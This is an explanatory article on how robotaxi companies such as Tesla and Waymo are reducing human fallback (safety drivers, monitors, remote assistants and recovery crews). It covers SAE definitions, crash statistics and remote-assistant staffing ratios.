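# Industry plans to phase out human fallback in robotaxis, delivery robots and humanoid robots

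## What human fallback is and the stages of its removal

Human fallback is the practice of having people help, correct or stop a robot when its software cannot handle a situation. These people include employees behind the wheel of test cars, remote workers at screens, and crews that drive out to fetch stranded vehicles. Companies that run robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers with nobody driving), sidewalk delivery robots and humanoid robots all employ them. Many companies describe at least some of these jobs as temporary, and some robotaxi companies have already removed staff from their cars.

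How much further the removal of human fallback can go depends partly on facts and partly on definitions. Under the industry's definition, a company can correctly call its fleet driverless even while dozens of people answer requests from its cars around the clock.

### The driving task and the stopped state

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (anywhere a person could drive). The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, builds on the "dynamic driving task", which is all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This work includes steering, controlling speed, noticing and responding to objects, planning maneuvers and signaling. J3016 classes moment-to-moment steering and braking as operational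 and planning maneuvers as tactical. Choosing destinations and waypoints is strategic and lies outside the task.

An automated driving system operates within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. When the system fails or leaves that domain, a person or the software must respond, which SAE International's J3016 calls "fallback". A person may keep driving. Otherwise the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition, defined by SAE as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3, a human must stay ready to take over, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after alerting that person. At Level 4, which includes driverless robotaxis, the software must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

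In SAE's narrow sense, then, a Level 4 car needs no human fallback. The everyday sense also includes the people who get a safely stopped car moving again. The September 2026 revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) states in its short description of Level 4 that human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk". That wording allows for a person who helps the car continue its trip but isn't needed to keep the passengers safe.

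The stopped state may mean a car parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights on, or one halted in its lane with traffic behind it. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticizes the term as ambiguous in a legal commentary. J3016 also covers only road vehicles. A sidewalk robot can usually stop where it is, but a two-legged humanoid has to keep balancing, so cutting its power is not a safe way to stop it.

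### Who helps, and with what powers

Seven roles recur. They differ in what the person can see, what the person can command and how quickly the person has to act.

| Role | Sees | Can command | Must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver, behind the wheel | The road directly, plus the software's displays | Steering, brakes and accelerator, all at once | Within a second or two |
| Safety monitor, often in the passenger seat | The road directly | A stop, but not normal driving | Within a second or two |
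| Crew of a following car | The vehicle from behind | At most a stop from a distance; more on foot | In seconds to stop it, in a minute or so to reach it |
| Remote supervisor | Live video and vehicle status, all the time | Usually a stop, or a call to other staff | In seconds, and without a prompt |
| Remote assistant | Camera and sensor views, once a request arrives | Answers, approvals and suggested paths, which the software may reject | With no fixed deadline |
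| Remote driver | Live video and vehicle status | Steering, braking and acceleration | In real time |
| Field recovery crew | The scene itself | Manual driving, towing, clearing the road | As soon as it can get there |

TRL's *Remote operation of CAVs*, a British study of connected and automated vehicles, describes the safety driver and an accompanying test assistant as continually watching both the surroundings and the vehicle's displays. A company gives up this constant attention when it moves to a system in which people look only on request.

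Remote supervision is the hardest role to place, because the same employee with the same stop button can count as a monitor under one definition and a driver under another. EUCAD's *Remote management operations* (2024), a set of slides from a European symposium, treats monitoring as a separate function in which someone watches the vehicle's state, continuously or at intervals, and responds promptly to problems. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) allows the watcher only very limited means of intervening. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) treat watching as a precondition of the other remote roles rather than a separate form of operation. Under the definition from BSI (2023), the British standards body, a person who watches the road from afar, ready for an immediate safety-critical intervention,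 is already driving remotely.

Company job titles are not much help in understanding what remote staff do. In early 2026 several companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, has "remote assistance specialists", and Zoox, a robotaxi company, has "TeleGuidance tacticians". Motional, another robotaxi company, wrote that it does not use remote assistance operators, but then described agents who approve or suggest paths for its cars. Remote staff also have different views. Zoox's staff can see what the software has detected and its planned next move, while Motional's can see the outside of the car but not the cabin.

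### Why the industry separates advice from driving

J3016 defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant person gives a driverless vehicle in response to an event so that the trip can continue. It defines remote driving as performing some or all of the driving task from a distance in real time. In November 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body linked to SAE, published a best practice for remote assistance. AVSC (2023) describes a process in which the vehicle gathers sensor data, a "trigger" beyond the system's design capabilities prompts a request, and a person replies with guidance but never takes direct control.

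Delay is one reason for the separation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of a quarter of a second for its assistants abroad. A car at 30 mph covers more than three meters in that time, so a person steering it remotely would be reacting to an outdated position. The delay matters much less when an assistant is answering a question from a stationary car. Security is another reason. Aurora points out that its trucks accept no remote steering, braking or accelerator commands, so an intruder could not control them that way.

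The third reason concerns responsibility. Remote assistants are not expected to spot danger and step in, and the vehicle has to stay safe if nobody answers. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls for help may be a business problem but are not in themselves a safety problem, and that the danger is a car that needs help but does not call for it.

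Aurora told the senator that it had "led the charge" for these definitions, and it has an obvious interest in showing that nobody steers its vehicles from an office. The distinction is also less clear than it appears in the letters. EUCAD's slides define remote assistance as help with tactical functions, but J3016 counts tactical maneuver planning as part of the driving task, all of which the vehicle is supposed to perform. An assistant who draws a path around an obstacle therefore does part of that task. The same problem arose in drafting United Nations guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to replace a note that the drafters had reached no consensus on definitions.

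Researchers disagree about whether a remote assistant may tell the vehicle's software what an object is. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that an assistant may recognize an object but may not pass the classification to the software, because recognition is part of the driving task. Other work that Shi and colleagues review allows it. Shi and colleagues themselves look at how the software processes the incoming message, which suggests a workable test. The person has assisted if the software still plans and checks the motion, but has driven if the software carries out steering and braking commands from outside.

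### A fallen branch, stage by stage

Suppose a storm drops a large branch across one lane of a two-lane street. A car can get past only by crossing the center line, which its software is not set up to do without permission. The durations here are rough estimates unless a company supplied them.

A safety driver who sees the branch can check for oncoming traffic and steer around it within a few seconds. A safety monitor can press a button to stop the car just as quickly, but the car then stays stopped until the software finds a way past, or the monitor calls a colleague or gets out and drags the branch aside, which takes one to several minutes. If another crew is following in a second car, they can move the branch instead. All of these people are at the scene and would notice the branch even if the software did not.

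A remote supervisor might also notice the branch on a screen, a moment later, and order the car to stop. Getting the car past the branch requires a different kind of authority, which the same person or someone else might hold. A remote driver could take control of the stationary car and steer it slowly around the branch in perhaps 30 seconds to two minutes. Tesla describes this as a last resort and caps the speed at 10 mph.

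In remote assistance, by contrast, the car stops by itself and sends its camera views to an assistant. It may also propose a path, such as one across the center line, which the assistant approves or replaces with another. If a cyclist then appears in the opposite lane, the software waits until the road is clear, even if the assistant has approved the path. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", which doesn't include the wait for a gap in traffic.

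Suppose that instead of a branch, a whole tree blocks both lanes. Neither remote advice nor remote driving can get the car past it. The car can turn around and take another route if it has room. If it is boxed in, it must wait for a field recovery crew, whose trip could easily take half an hour in a city after a storm. At the last stage of removal, the software handles the single branch without requesting help, and the passengers may not notice. Someone still has to saw through the tree, though not necessarily an employee of the robotaxi company.

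### Three things "removing the human" can mean

In the first stage, the human fallback moves from the vehicle to a remote location. Under J3016, operation is driverless when the vehicle is empty or the people in it are neither drivers nor ready to take over. The definition does not limit how many people may watch remotely. A company that replaces each safety driver with one remote driver therefore saves no labor, even though its cars no longer have drivers on board.

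A safety driver can lose authority while staying in the car. For example, a driver who moves to the passenger seat with only a stop button can do much less. Shi and colleagues use the term "remote intervention" for a role between remote driving and remote advice, in which a person releases a waiting vehicle, orders a safe stop or switches the automation off, but does not steer.

The third meaning is fewer people per robot. Waymo reported about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Such a ratio depends on what authority the assistants have, because one person can advise many cars in turn but drive only one at a time. It also excludes field crews and other staff who don't work at a remote desk.

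### Two views of where this ends

On the scaffolding view, human fallback is temporary and produces the data that will make it unnecessary. Motional comes close to stating this view when it says that path plans its staff have reviewed can become training data "intended to reduce the need for assistance over time". Fallback could turn out to be temporary even if its data contributes little, because simulation or better models might be what lets the software work without help.

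The permanence view holds that some human fallback will always be needed, or should always be kept. The first claim is factual and rests on the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. On this view, new ones keep appearing however many a company solves. The second claim is normative: a person ought to be able to oversee and stop these machines even if the need hardly ever arises.

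| | Scaffolding view | Permanence view, factual form | Permanence view, normative form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request rate | Falls toward zero, with temporary rises in new places | Falls, then levels off above zero | No prediction |
| Total headcount | Eventually shrinks while fleets grow, and ends at or near zero | Never reaches zero and may grow with the fleet | Should stay above zero whatever the request rate |
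| Operator authority | Shrinks from driving to advice to nothing | Somebody keeps the power to move or free a stuck robot | Somebody should keep the power to stop or overrule it |

Both factual positions predict that requests per mile will fall at first, so a falling rate does little to decide between them. In 2022, help with unusual static obstacles, the category that includes the branch, made up about 90% of Motional's remote interactions. By early 2026 it made up about 6%. The drop could mean that this category of problem is nearly solved, as the scaffolding view suggests, or that other kinds of request have replaced the old ones, as the long-tail view predicts. Motional gave only shares, not the total number of requests, so its figures can't settle the question. A rate can also fall because the software has become wrongly confident rather than more capable, which is Koopman's warning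 about the car that does not call.

Headcount is a better test, though a slow one. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes two minutes of a person's time, about 33 people are busy at any moment. If the fleet grows to 10,000 and each car sends one request every ten hours, the request rate per car has fallen by 90%, but about 33 people are still busy. Only a per-car rate that keeps falling faster than the fleet grows would support the scaffolding view.

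Expectations within the field are mixed. The literature that Shi and colleagues survey calls remote operation a "bridging technology", which implies that it is temporary. In August 2026, AVSC (2026) issued a best practice on training and qualifying remote assistants, including recurrent training and operator well-being. Companies do not usually write such guidance for a job they expect to abolish next year, but it is consistent with a job that lasts ten years or one that is permanent.

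Measurements of this kind cannot settle the normative form. Even if requests fell to one per million miles, a supporter could still want a person on duty, just as buildings keep fire extinguishers. The normative form can also make the evidence for the factual form harder to interpret, because a law may require remote staff whether or not the cars need them.

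## Tesla's robotaxis from seated monitors to empty cars

Tesla has removed employees from its robotaxis in stages that outsiders can date. It began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of every car. By September 2026 it was offering rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Its use of remote staff is much harder to track, because Tesla has not published how many it has or how often its cars request their help.

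### From Austin to eight cities

Tesla's Austin service opened on June 22, 2025, with about a dozen cars, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Electrek reported that the safety monitors kept a finger on a kill switch throughout the ride. Tesla also sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, but employees drive those cars. The company lacks the California permits needed to carry passengers without a driver, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*.

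In December 2025 Tesla tested cars on Austin streets with nobody inside. The first public rides without a monitor in the car followed on January 22, 2026, in a handful of cars operating alongside the monitored fleet. Observers reported that a second Tesla was following some of them, so on those rides Tesla had moved the monitor's job to another car. Teslarati reported that people who had traveled to Austin for an unmonitored ride had trouble getting one.

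The service grew slowly over the next six months. Tesla started unmonitored rides in Dallas in April, using its Model Y, and opened the whole Austin area to unmonitored cars in early June. HNGN's *Tesla Expands Service of Unsupervised Robotaxis To Entire Austria [sic] Metro Area* (2026) covered the Austin expansion, along with doubts about fleet size and waiting times. UA.News reports that the network's cars drove fewer miles with paying passengers in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first.

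Tesla's mileage without monitors then rose quickly. On July 22, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president for AI, told investors that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without them (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026). On September 3, Tesla announced that the total had passed one million (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). Public Cybercab rides began in limited parts of Austin shortly afterward and reached Dallas on November 19 (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026). By then, Model Y robotaxis were running around the clock in eight cities. When Tesla announced its San Antonio service, it did not specify whether safety operators would ride in the cars.

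On December 2 Tesla claimed ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not determine whether the total includes monitored rides or testing. Tesla's earlier figures give some reason for doubt. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives 3.1 million driverless miles up to October 18 and a live counter reading of 3.64 million a week later, an increase of about 75,000 miles a day. Reaching ten million by December 2 would have taken about 167,000 a day. The Texas fleet grew by only about half in that period, so either each car also drove much more or the new total includes miles that the October figure left out.

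### Musk's dates

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has forecast driverless service many times, usually on earnings calls or at public events.

| Date of forecast | What Musk forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxi rides began in June 2025 |
| January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin in June 2025 with nobody in the cars | Paid rides began that month with a monitor in every car |
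| July 2025 | Service for about half the US population by the end of 2025, if regulators allowed it | Austin with monitors and the Bay Area with drivers |
| October 2025 | No safety staff in large parts of Austin by the end of 2025, and service in eight to ten metropolitan areas | First public rides without monitors on January 22, 2026; two areas at the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | Very widespread US service by the end of 2026 | Eight cities by November, some with very few cars |

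Tesla missed Musk's October 2025 forecast for removing monitors from its Austin cars by about three weeks if one car without a monitor counts. If removal means the end of monitored rides in the city, Tesla missed it by about seven months, because those rides seem to have stopped only around the beginning of August.

Tesla came closer to meeting its target for the number of markets. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported a plan for seven new operating areas in 2026. By November Tesla had added Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando, Tampa and Miami, which makes seven if Fort Worth counts separately from Dallas. However, UA.News put the Fort Worth fleet at 24 vehicles and Miami's at five. In late October, Tesla still listed Phoenix and Las Vegas, where it had been testing for months, as coming cities with no dates.

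Musk has so far been right about the direction of change, but nearly all his dates have been too early, so his forecasts are weak evidence about when any remaining human role will end.

### How outsiders counted the monitors

In the summer of 2026, Tesla did not publish how many of its cars carried a monitor. The main outside measure came from Ethan McKanna's crowdsourced website, Robotaxi Tracker. Most of its data comes from riders whose app automatically logs their trips, and McKanna adds other crowdsourced and public information. The site marks license plates as supervised or unsupervised.

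In August McKanna told The Verge that all 170 Austin rides on the tracker over the previous two weeks, in 54 cars, had run without a monitor. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* adds that McKanna had spent that summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. His count is therefore less independent than it looks, though that doesn't make it wrong, and riders posting on Reddit and X described the same change.

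A week earlier, the site had shown 28 active unmonitored cars across six markets. McKanna explained that some of his figures had lagged and he had found more cars after revising his sources, so the Austin count rose partly because his data improved. The Next Web also repeats a report that Tesla's Austin fleet had shrunk to about 17 cars, which is hard to reconcile with 54 and may be based on older data.

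The 170 rides were not a random sample. People who install a tracking app are probably enthusiasts, a few of them may account for many of the rides, and the data omit any car that no participant used. Had the sample been random, it would have shown with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2% of Austin rides still had a monitor.

The August finding conflicts with claims that the fleet was already "fully unsupervised" in June. HNGN reported in a June headline that Tesla had removed its monitors six months earlier, but the first rides without them were then less than five months old. If every monitor had gone by June, McKanna would not have seen supervised rides stop around the start of August, or plates change category. Under the June announcement, unmonitored cars could travel anywhere in the service area, but monitored cars could still operate there. The tracker's lag may also explain part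 of the discrepancy, since a car that lost its monitor in June would keep its old label until somebody logged a new ride.

Some Tesla cars still carried safety monitors in August. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) describes a federal crash report from that month about a Cybercab with a monitor on board. The report is compatible with McKanna's count of public rides because the public could not yet hail Cybercabs.

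Crowdsourced tracking also can't detect remote help. A passenger can see that the front seats are empty but not whether someone in an office has approved the car's next move. In August a rider in Austin filmed a robotaxi that crept toward a row of plastic posts, backed up, crept forward again and drove through them. Street View images show the posts in place since at least February 2024. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether the software chose that path alone or a remote operator approved it.

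On November 17 the Texas state register listed 1,507 Teslas for driverless operation, 773 of them Cybercabs, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cautions that a registered car may not be carrying riders.

### What Tesla's remote operators may do

The fullest account of Tesla's remote staff is the company's letter to Senator Markey of March 26, 2026. Tesla wrote that its operators work through a queue of requests from cars and riders, and connect to a car only when internal software assigns it to them. By this description, the operators are remote assistants, and nobody watches the whole fleet for trouble.

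Once connected, an operator can talk with the rider, advise the car or change its path. The operator can also send single commands, such as:

- a nudge, which moves the car a short distance forward or backward at low speed;
- a new destination or waypoint;
- a system reboot;
- locking or unlocking the doors.

Changing a waypoint is clearly assistance. A nudge is harder to classify, because Tesla did not explain whether the software checks that the way is clear before moving the car.

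As a last resort, the operator may drive the car directly. Tesla allows the takeover only at 2 mph or less and then caps the speed at 10 mph, though elsewhere in the letter it says direct control starts only from a standstill. The car must also confirm that the connection is good and its own systems are healthy before it accepts commands. The speed cap makes delay less dangerous, since a car at 10 mph moves only about 1.1 meters in a quarter of a second.

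Because of these limits, the remote driver does not replace the safety monitor. A monitor could stop a car about to hit a cyclist at 30 mph, but a remote driver cannot take control at that speed, so an unmonitored car depends entirely on its software to prevent such a crash. Tesla described remote driving as a way to move a badly placed vehicle without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff, so it partly replaces field recovery.

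In its letter, Tesla named two centers, in Austin and Palo Alto, but gave no headcount. It did not answer the senator's questions about how often cars request help, how long the delays are and whether remote staff had contributed to any crashes. Citing trade secrets, it also withheld its internal policies, which would include any limit on vehicles per operator.

Tesla did commit in its letter to "continue to build robust remote assistance operations" as the service grows. It was writing to a senator and presented these posts as good American jobs, so it had a reason to stress hiring, but the letter does not describe the work as temporary. Without a headcount or a request rate, outsiders cannot tell whether the remote staff is growing more slowly than the fleet.

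### Crashes with and without a monitor

Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. NHTSA does not collect data on how many miles these systems drive, so the crash rates below combine its crash counts with distances that Tesla announced or journalists estimated.

| Period | Person in the car | Reported crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
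|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to October 2025 | Monitor | 4 | 250,000 | 62,500 |
| June to November 2025 | Monitor | 9 | 500,000 or 700,000 | About 55,000 or 78,000 |
| June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Monitor | 14 | About 800,000 | About 57,000 |
| January 22 to September 2026 | None | 24 | Nearly 2 million | About 83,000 |

In the second row, Electrek divided the nine crashes by about 500,000 miles, but Fortune (2026) later reported 700,000 paid miles through November, which makes the rate about 30% lower. Paid miles are an imperfect measure because a car can also crash on its way to pick someone up. The 800,000 figure in the third row is an estimate.

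Press reports in February 2026 concluded from the third row that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) puts the robotaxis' crash rate at four times Tesla's own figure for human drivers (one minor collision per 229,000 miles), nearly nine times a figure EVXL attributes to NHTSA (one crash per 500,000 miles), and about three and a half times a figure that includes minor collisions drivers never report (one per 200,000 miles). None of these comparisons is like for like, because robotaxi companies have to report contacts that a human driver might not mention to anyone, including ones in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi.

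Injury counts can also change. Tesla first reported its July 2025 crash as property damage only. In December, it filed another report that added minor injuries and a hospitalization, according to Claims Journal.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 through September 2026, 19 with monitors and 24 without, and says remote operators were driving in five. There were three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Motorhead concludes that crashes grew faster than mileage.

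Tesla's own mileage claims suggest that the crash rate per mile fell while the monthly crash count rose. They imply roughly one crash per 42,000 driverless miles up to late July, one per 69,000 from then until early September, and about one per 160,000 during September. The periods do not line up exactly, and late reports may still raise the September count.

The last row of the table has the best rate, but this doesn't show that removing the monitors made the cars safer, because the software, cities and streets also changed between the two periods. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented, which one would need to know to judge how removing them affected safety.

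In July, Elluswamy claimed "zero notable incidents", but Tesla did not define "notable", and Motorhead's count shows driverless crashes in both May and June. Even a clean record over 380,000 miles would be weak evidence of safety. Live in the Future, a little-known website, calculated that a human driver would have about a 35% chance of matching it. Its benchmark implies about 1.06 crashes over that distance, and if crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of none is e<sup>−1.06</sup>, or about 0.35. Getting that chance below 5% would take about 1.1 million miles.

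By October, limited mileage was no longer the main problem in judging the cars' safety. Tesla's first Robotaxi Safety Report, which Tesla Mag summarizes, covers 3.1 million miles with no safety employee on board and lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury collisions over the same distance. At that rate, the chance of having no injury collisions is about one in 9,000.

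That result depends on what counts as an injury collision. Tesla, to its credit, includes crashes in which a remote operator was helping or driving, but it counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. It left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and one person went to the hospital. Leaving out such crashes is reasonable if the question is who caused the harm, but the comparison favors Tesla unless the estimate for human drivers follows the same rule.

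The crashes have also happened at low speeds. In the 43 reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026), and none happened on a highway. The reports are therefore weak evidence of safety on faster roads. They are also no use for estimating the risk of death, since US traffic deaths occur only a little more than once per 100 million miles. Waymo, by comparison, had driven more than 271 million miles by June 2026. NHTSA is also looking at reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), though none of those incidents involved a collision or an injury.

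### A car that nobody on board can drive

When a Model Y robotaxi gets stuck, Tesla can try remote advice, then a nudge, then remote driving. If these all fail, a field employee can get behind the wheel and drive it away. Nobody can do that with a Cybercab, including police officers and firefighters, and a safety monitor on board could at most stop the car.

Once a Cybercab's software fails, remote driving is the last ordinary way to move the car under its own power, and it requires a good connection and working vehicle systems. A flood, a crash or a network failure can disable the car and the remote link together, and somebody then has to tow the car or load it onto a truck. The Cybercab therefore makes Tesla more dependent on its remote staff and recovery crews when the software fails.

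It also makes the removal of the driver hard to reverse. If a software fault or a regulator required it, Tesla could put drivers back into its Model Ys within days, but it could not do so with a Cybercab as it leaves the production line. AutoGuide reports that Tesla tests Cybercabs with steering wheels and human drivers in places where it has no driverless permit. Four of those test cars were in reported crashes in September 2026, one at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla certified a vehicle without conventional manual controls, according to Infobae's *En video* (2026).

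In November Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990, with deliveries planned for December, and Musk announced a larger Model Y without a wheel or pedals. A private owner whose Cybercab stops in the road will need Tesla's remote staff or a tow truck. Tesla also plans a building at its Berlin factory that could produce up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029. At Waymo's February 2026 ratio of about 43 vehicles per remote assistant, one year's output would need about 23,000 remote assistants on duty at a time. Private cars would need fewer because they spend most of the day parked, but production on that scale still assumes that each car will need help far less often than today's robotaxis do.

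## Waymo's driverless service and its remote assistants

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, five years before Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers. Unlike Tesla, it has also published how many remote assistants it has on duty. Waymo therefore offers better evidence on whether remote work shrinks as the software improves, although it keeps secret how often its cars request help.

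### From Phoenix to three launches in a day

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Its driverless service expanded from Phoenix to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The study behind that summary, *Rise of the machines* by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), gives 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. By Waymo's count, the total across four markets reached 170.7 million by the end of 2025. About 120 million of those miles were driven in 2025, three times as many as in 2024.

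Waymo follows roughly the same sequence in each new city. A trained specialist first sits at the wheel while the company maps the streets and tests its software on them. Waymo then removes the specialist and carries only its employees before opening rides to the public. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Waymo mở rộng xe tự lái hoàn toàn tại bốn thành phố* describes the employee stage in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. All but Las Vegas opened to the public on September 1, 2026, as Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* Later that month, The Straits Times' *Waymo’s driverless ride-share cars to start offering services in Singapore in 2028* reported Waymo service in 15 US cities.

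The main change comes at the employee stage, because an employee who rides as a passenger has no driving duty. From then on, the car and its remote assistants must operate without anyone on board to catch mistakes. The public stage changes who bears the risk and how many people bear it.

The first stage can be long outside the United States. In Singapore, specialists will drive the cars manually during 2027 while Waymo adapts the software to local road layouts and monsoon weather, and public driverless rides are planned for 2028 if regulators approve, according to CNA's *Alphabet's Waymo to launch driverless ride-hailing service in Singapore by 2028*. In Germany, Waymo also plans to start with mapping and specialists at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

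The Singapore plan lists tasks for the manual stage but gives no threshold for ending it, such as a number of miles without an intervention. Waymo does describe one software check, a test with every release that the car refuses unsafe paths suggested by a remote assistant. Outsiders can use announcements like these to date the stages, but not to judge whether a city was ready.

Waymo can also return to using human drivers where it has run a driverless service. It withdrew its passenger service from freeways in November 2026 but kept testing there with specialists at the wheel, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

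### One request for help

Most details about remote assistance come from Waymo's letter to Senator Markey of February 17, 2026. The car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle that leaves it more than one way to proceed. It may do so even when its software could confidently continue alone, because Waymo considers a second opinion useful redundancy.

Waymo's system next matches the request with an available assistant who is certified for that type of question. Assistants train and pass tests for each type separately, and their accounts give them access only to the tools they have qualified to use. An easy question might be whether a passenger has left the car or the cabin is clean. A harder task might be suggesting a path around something in the road.

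While the assistant looks at the scene, the software stays in control of the car and keeps trying to resolve the question it sent. Waymo wrote that in the "vast majority" of cases, the software does so before the assistant replies. If the advice arrives first, the software checks it against current sensor data and then follows, delays or rejects it. In one video published by Waymo, a car holds back from a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make room and the assistant proposes that it merge again. The assistant then returns to a common pool and may next receive a request from a car in a different city.

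About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for the American centers and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The overseas link therefore adds roughly 0.2 seconds per round trip to an exchange that already takes seconds. If the connection fails completely, the car is supposed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

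Waymo's "matter of seconds" is an average, so some waits may be long. In *Are robotaxis finally here?*, Domonoske, a reporter for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a Waymo she had ordered in Los Angeles that stopped in the middle of an intersection and blocked a construction crew's truck. A worker shouted and waved at the car, but it took about four minutes to get out of the way. It is unclear from her account whether the car had requested help or whether its software had rejected an answer.

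### The Event Response Team

Waymo gives its most difficult remote work to a senior group, the Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to the police and to riders, arrange towing and collect the data that Waymo must report to regulators. A taxi driver would do much of this work after a crash. Better driving software would not do it, but could reduce it by preventing crashes. Even if each car crashes less often, though, total crashes can rise as the fleet grows.

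The team also has a tool for moving a robotaxi that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained member can prompt the car to roll forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Waymo told the senator that it has no staff who can start driving a car remotely, and it described this tool separately as an extra safeguard. The tool is nevertheless close to remote driving, since a person decides when the car moves and the movement is not part of a route the software planned. It is much more limited than Tesla's remote driving, which allows speeds up to 10 mph. At 2 mph, a car travels about 13 centimeters during the 150-millisecond delay from an American center.

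In 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance program. The auditors spent several days at one of the centers, reviewed training and daily operations, and examined whether the assistants were assisting rather than driving. According to Waymo, they confirmed that its policies and practices follow the 2023 best practice from AVSC, the industry consortium. Waymo believes it is the first company to undergo such an audit.

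The audit is useful support for Waymo's description of the job because outsiders watched people doing it. However, it measured Waymo against a standard the industry wrote for itself, and the public learned the result from Waymo. Meeting that standard also doesn't show how often cars need help or how often the help is wrong. Waymo tracks errors internally. It withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, but it did not tell the senator how many times this had happened.

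### What 70 assistants imply

Waymo had kept its staffing numbers confidential until that week, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. In a blog post published on the same day as the letter, Waymo said it had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. If about 70 assistants are on duty throughout the week, that is roughly 340 miles and 34 rides for each hour an assistant works.

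| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per assistant on duty | 3,000 ÷ 70 | About 43 |
| Assistant-hours per week | 70 × 168 | 11,760 |
| Miles per assistant-hour | 4,000,000 ÷ 11,760 | About 340 |
| Assistant-minutes per ride | 11,760 × 60 ÷ 400,000 | About 1.8 |

The last two results are upper limits on how much help the cars receive. They count every minute on duty as a minute of help, but assistants spend part of a shift waiting, and a company has to staff for the busiest moments rather than the average one. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend an hour on a single crash. An average ride therefore uses at most about 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time, and probably much less, and the cars drive at least 340 miles for each hour of actual help.

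The per-ride bound of 1.8 minutes includes any help given to empty cars, which can also get stuck on their way to a pickup. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. The 3,000 vehicles used to calculate vehicles per assistant include cars that are charging or under repair, so each assistant covers fewer than 43 cars on the road.

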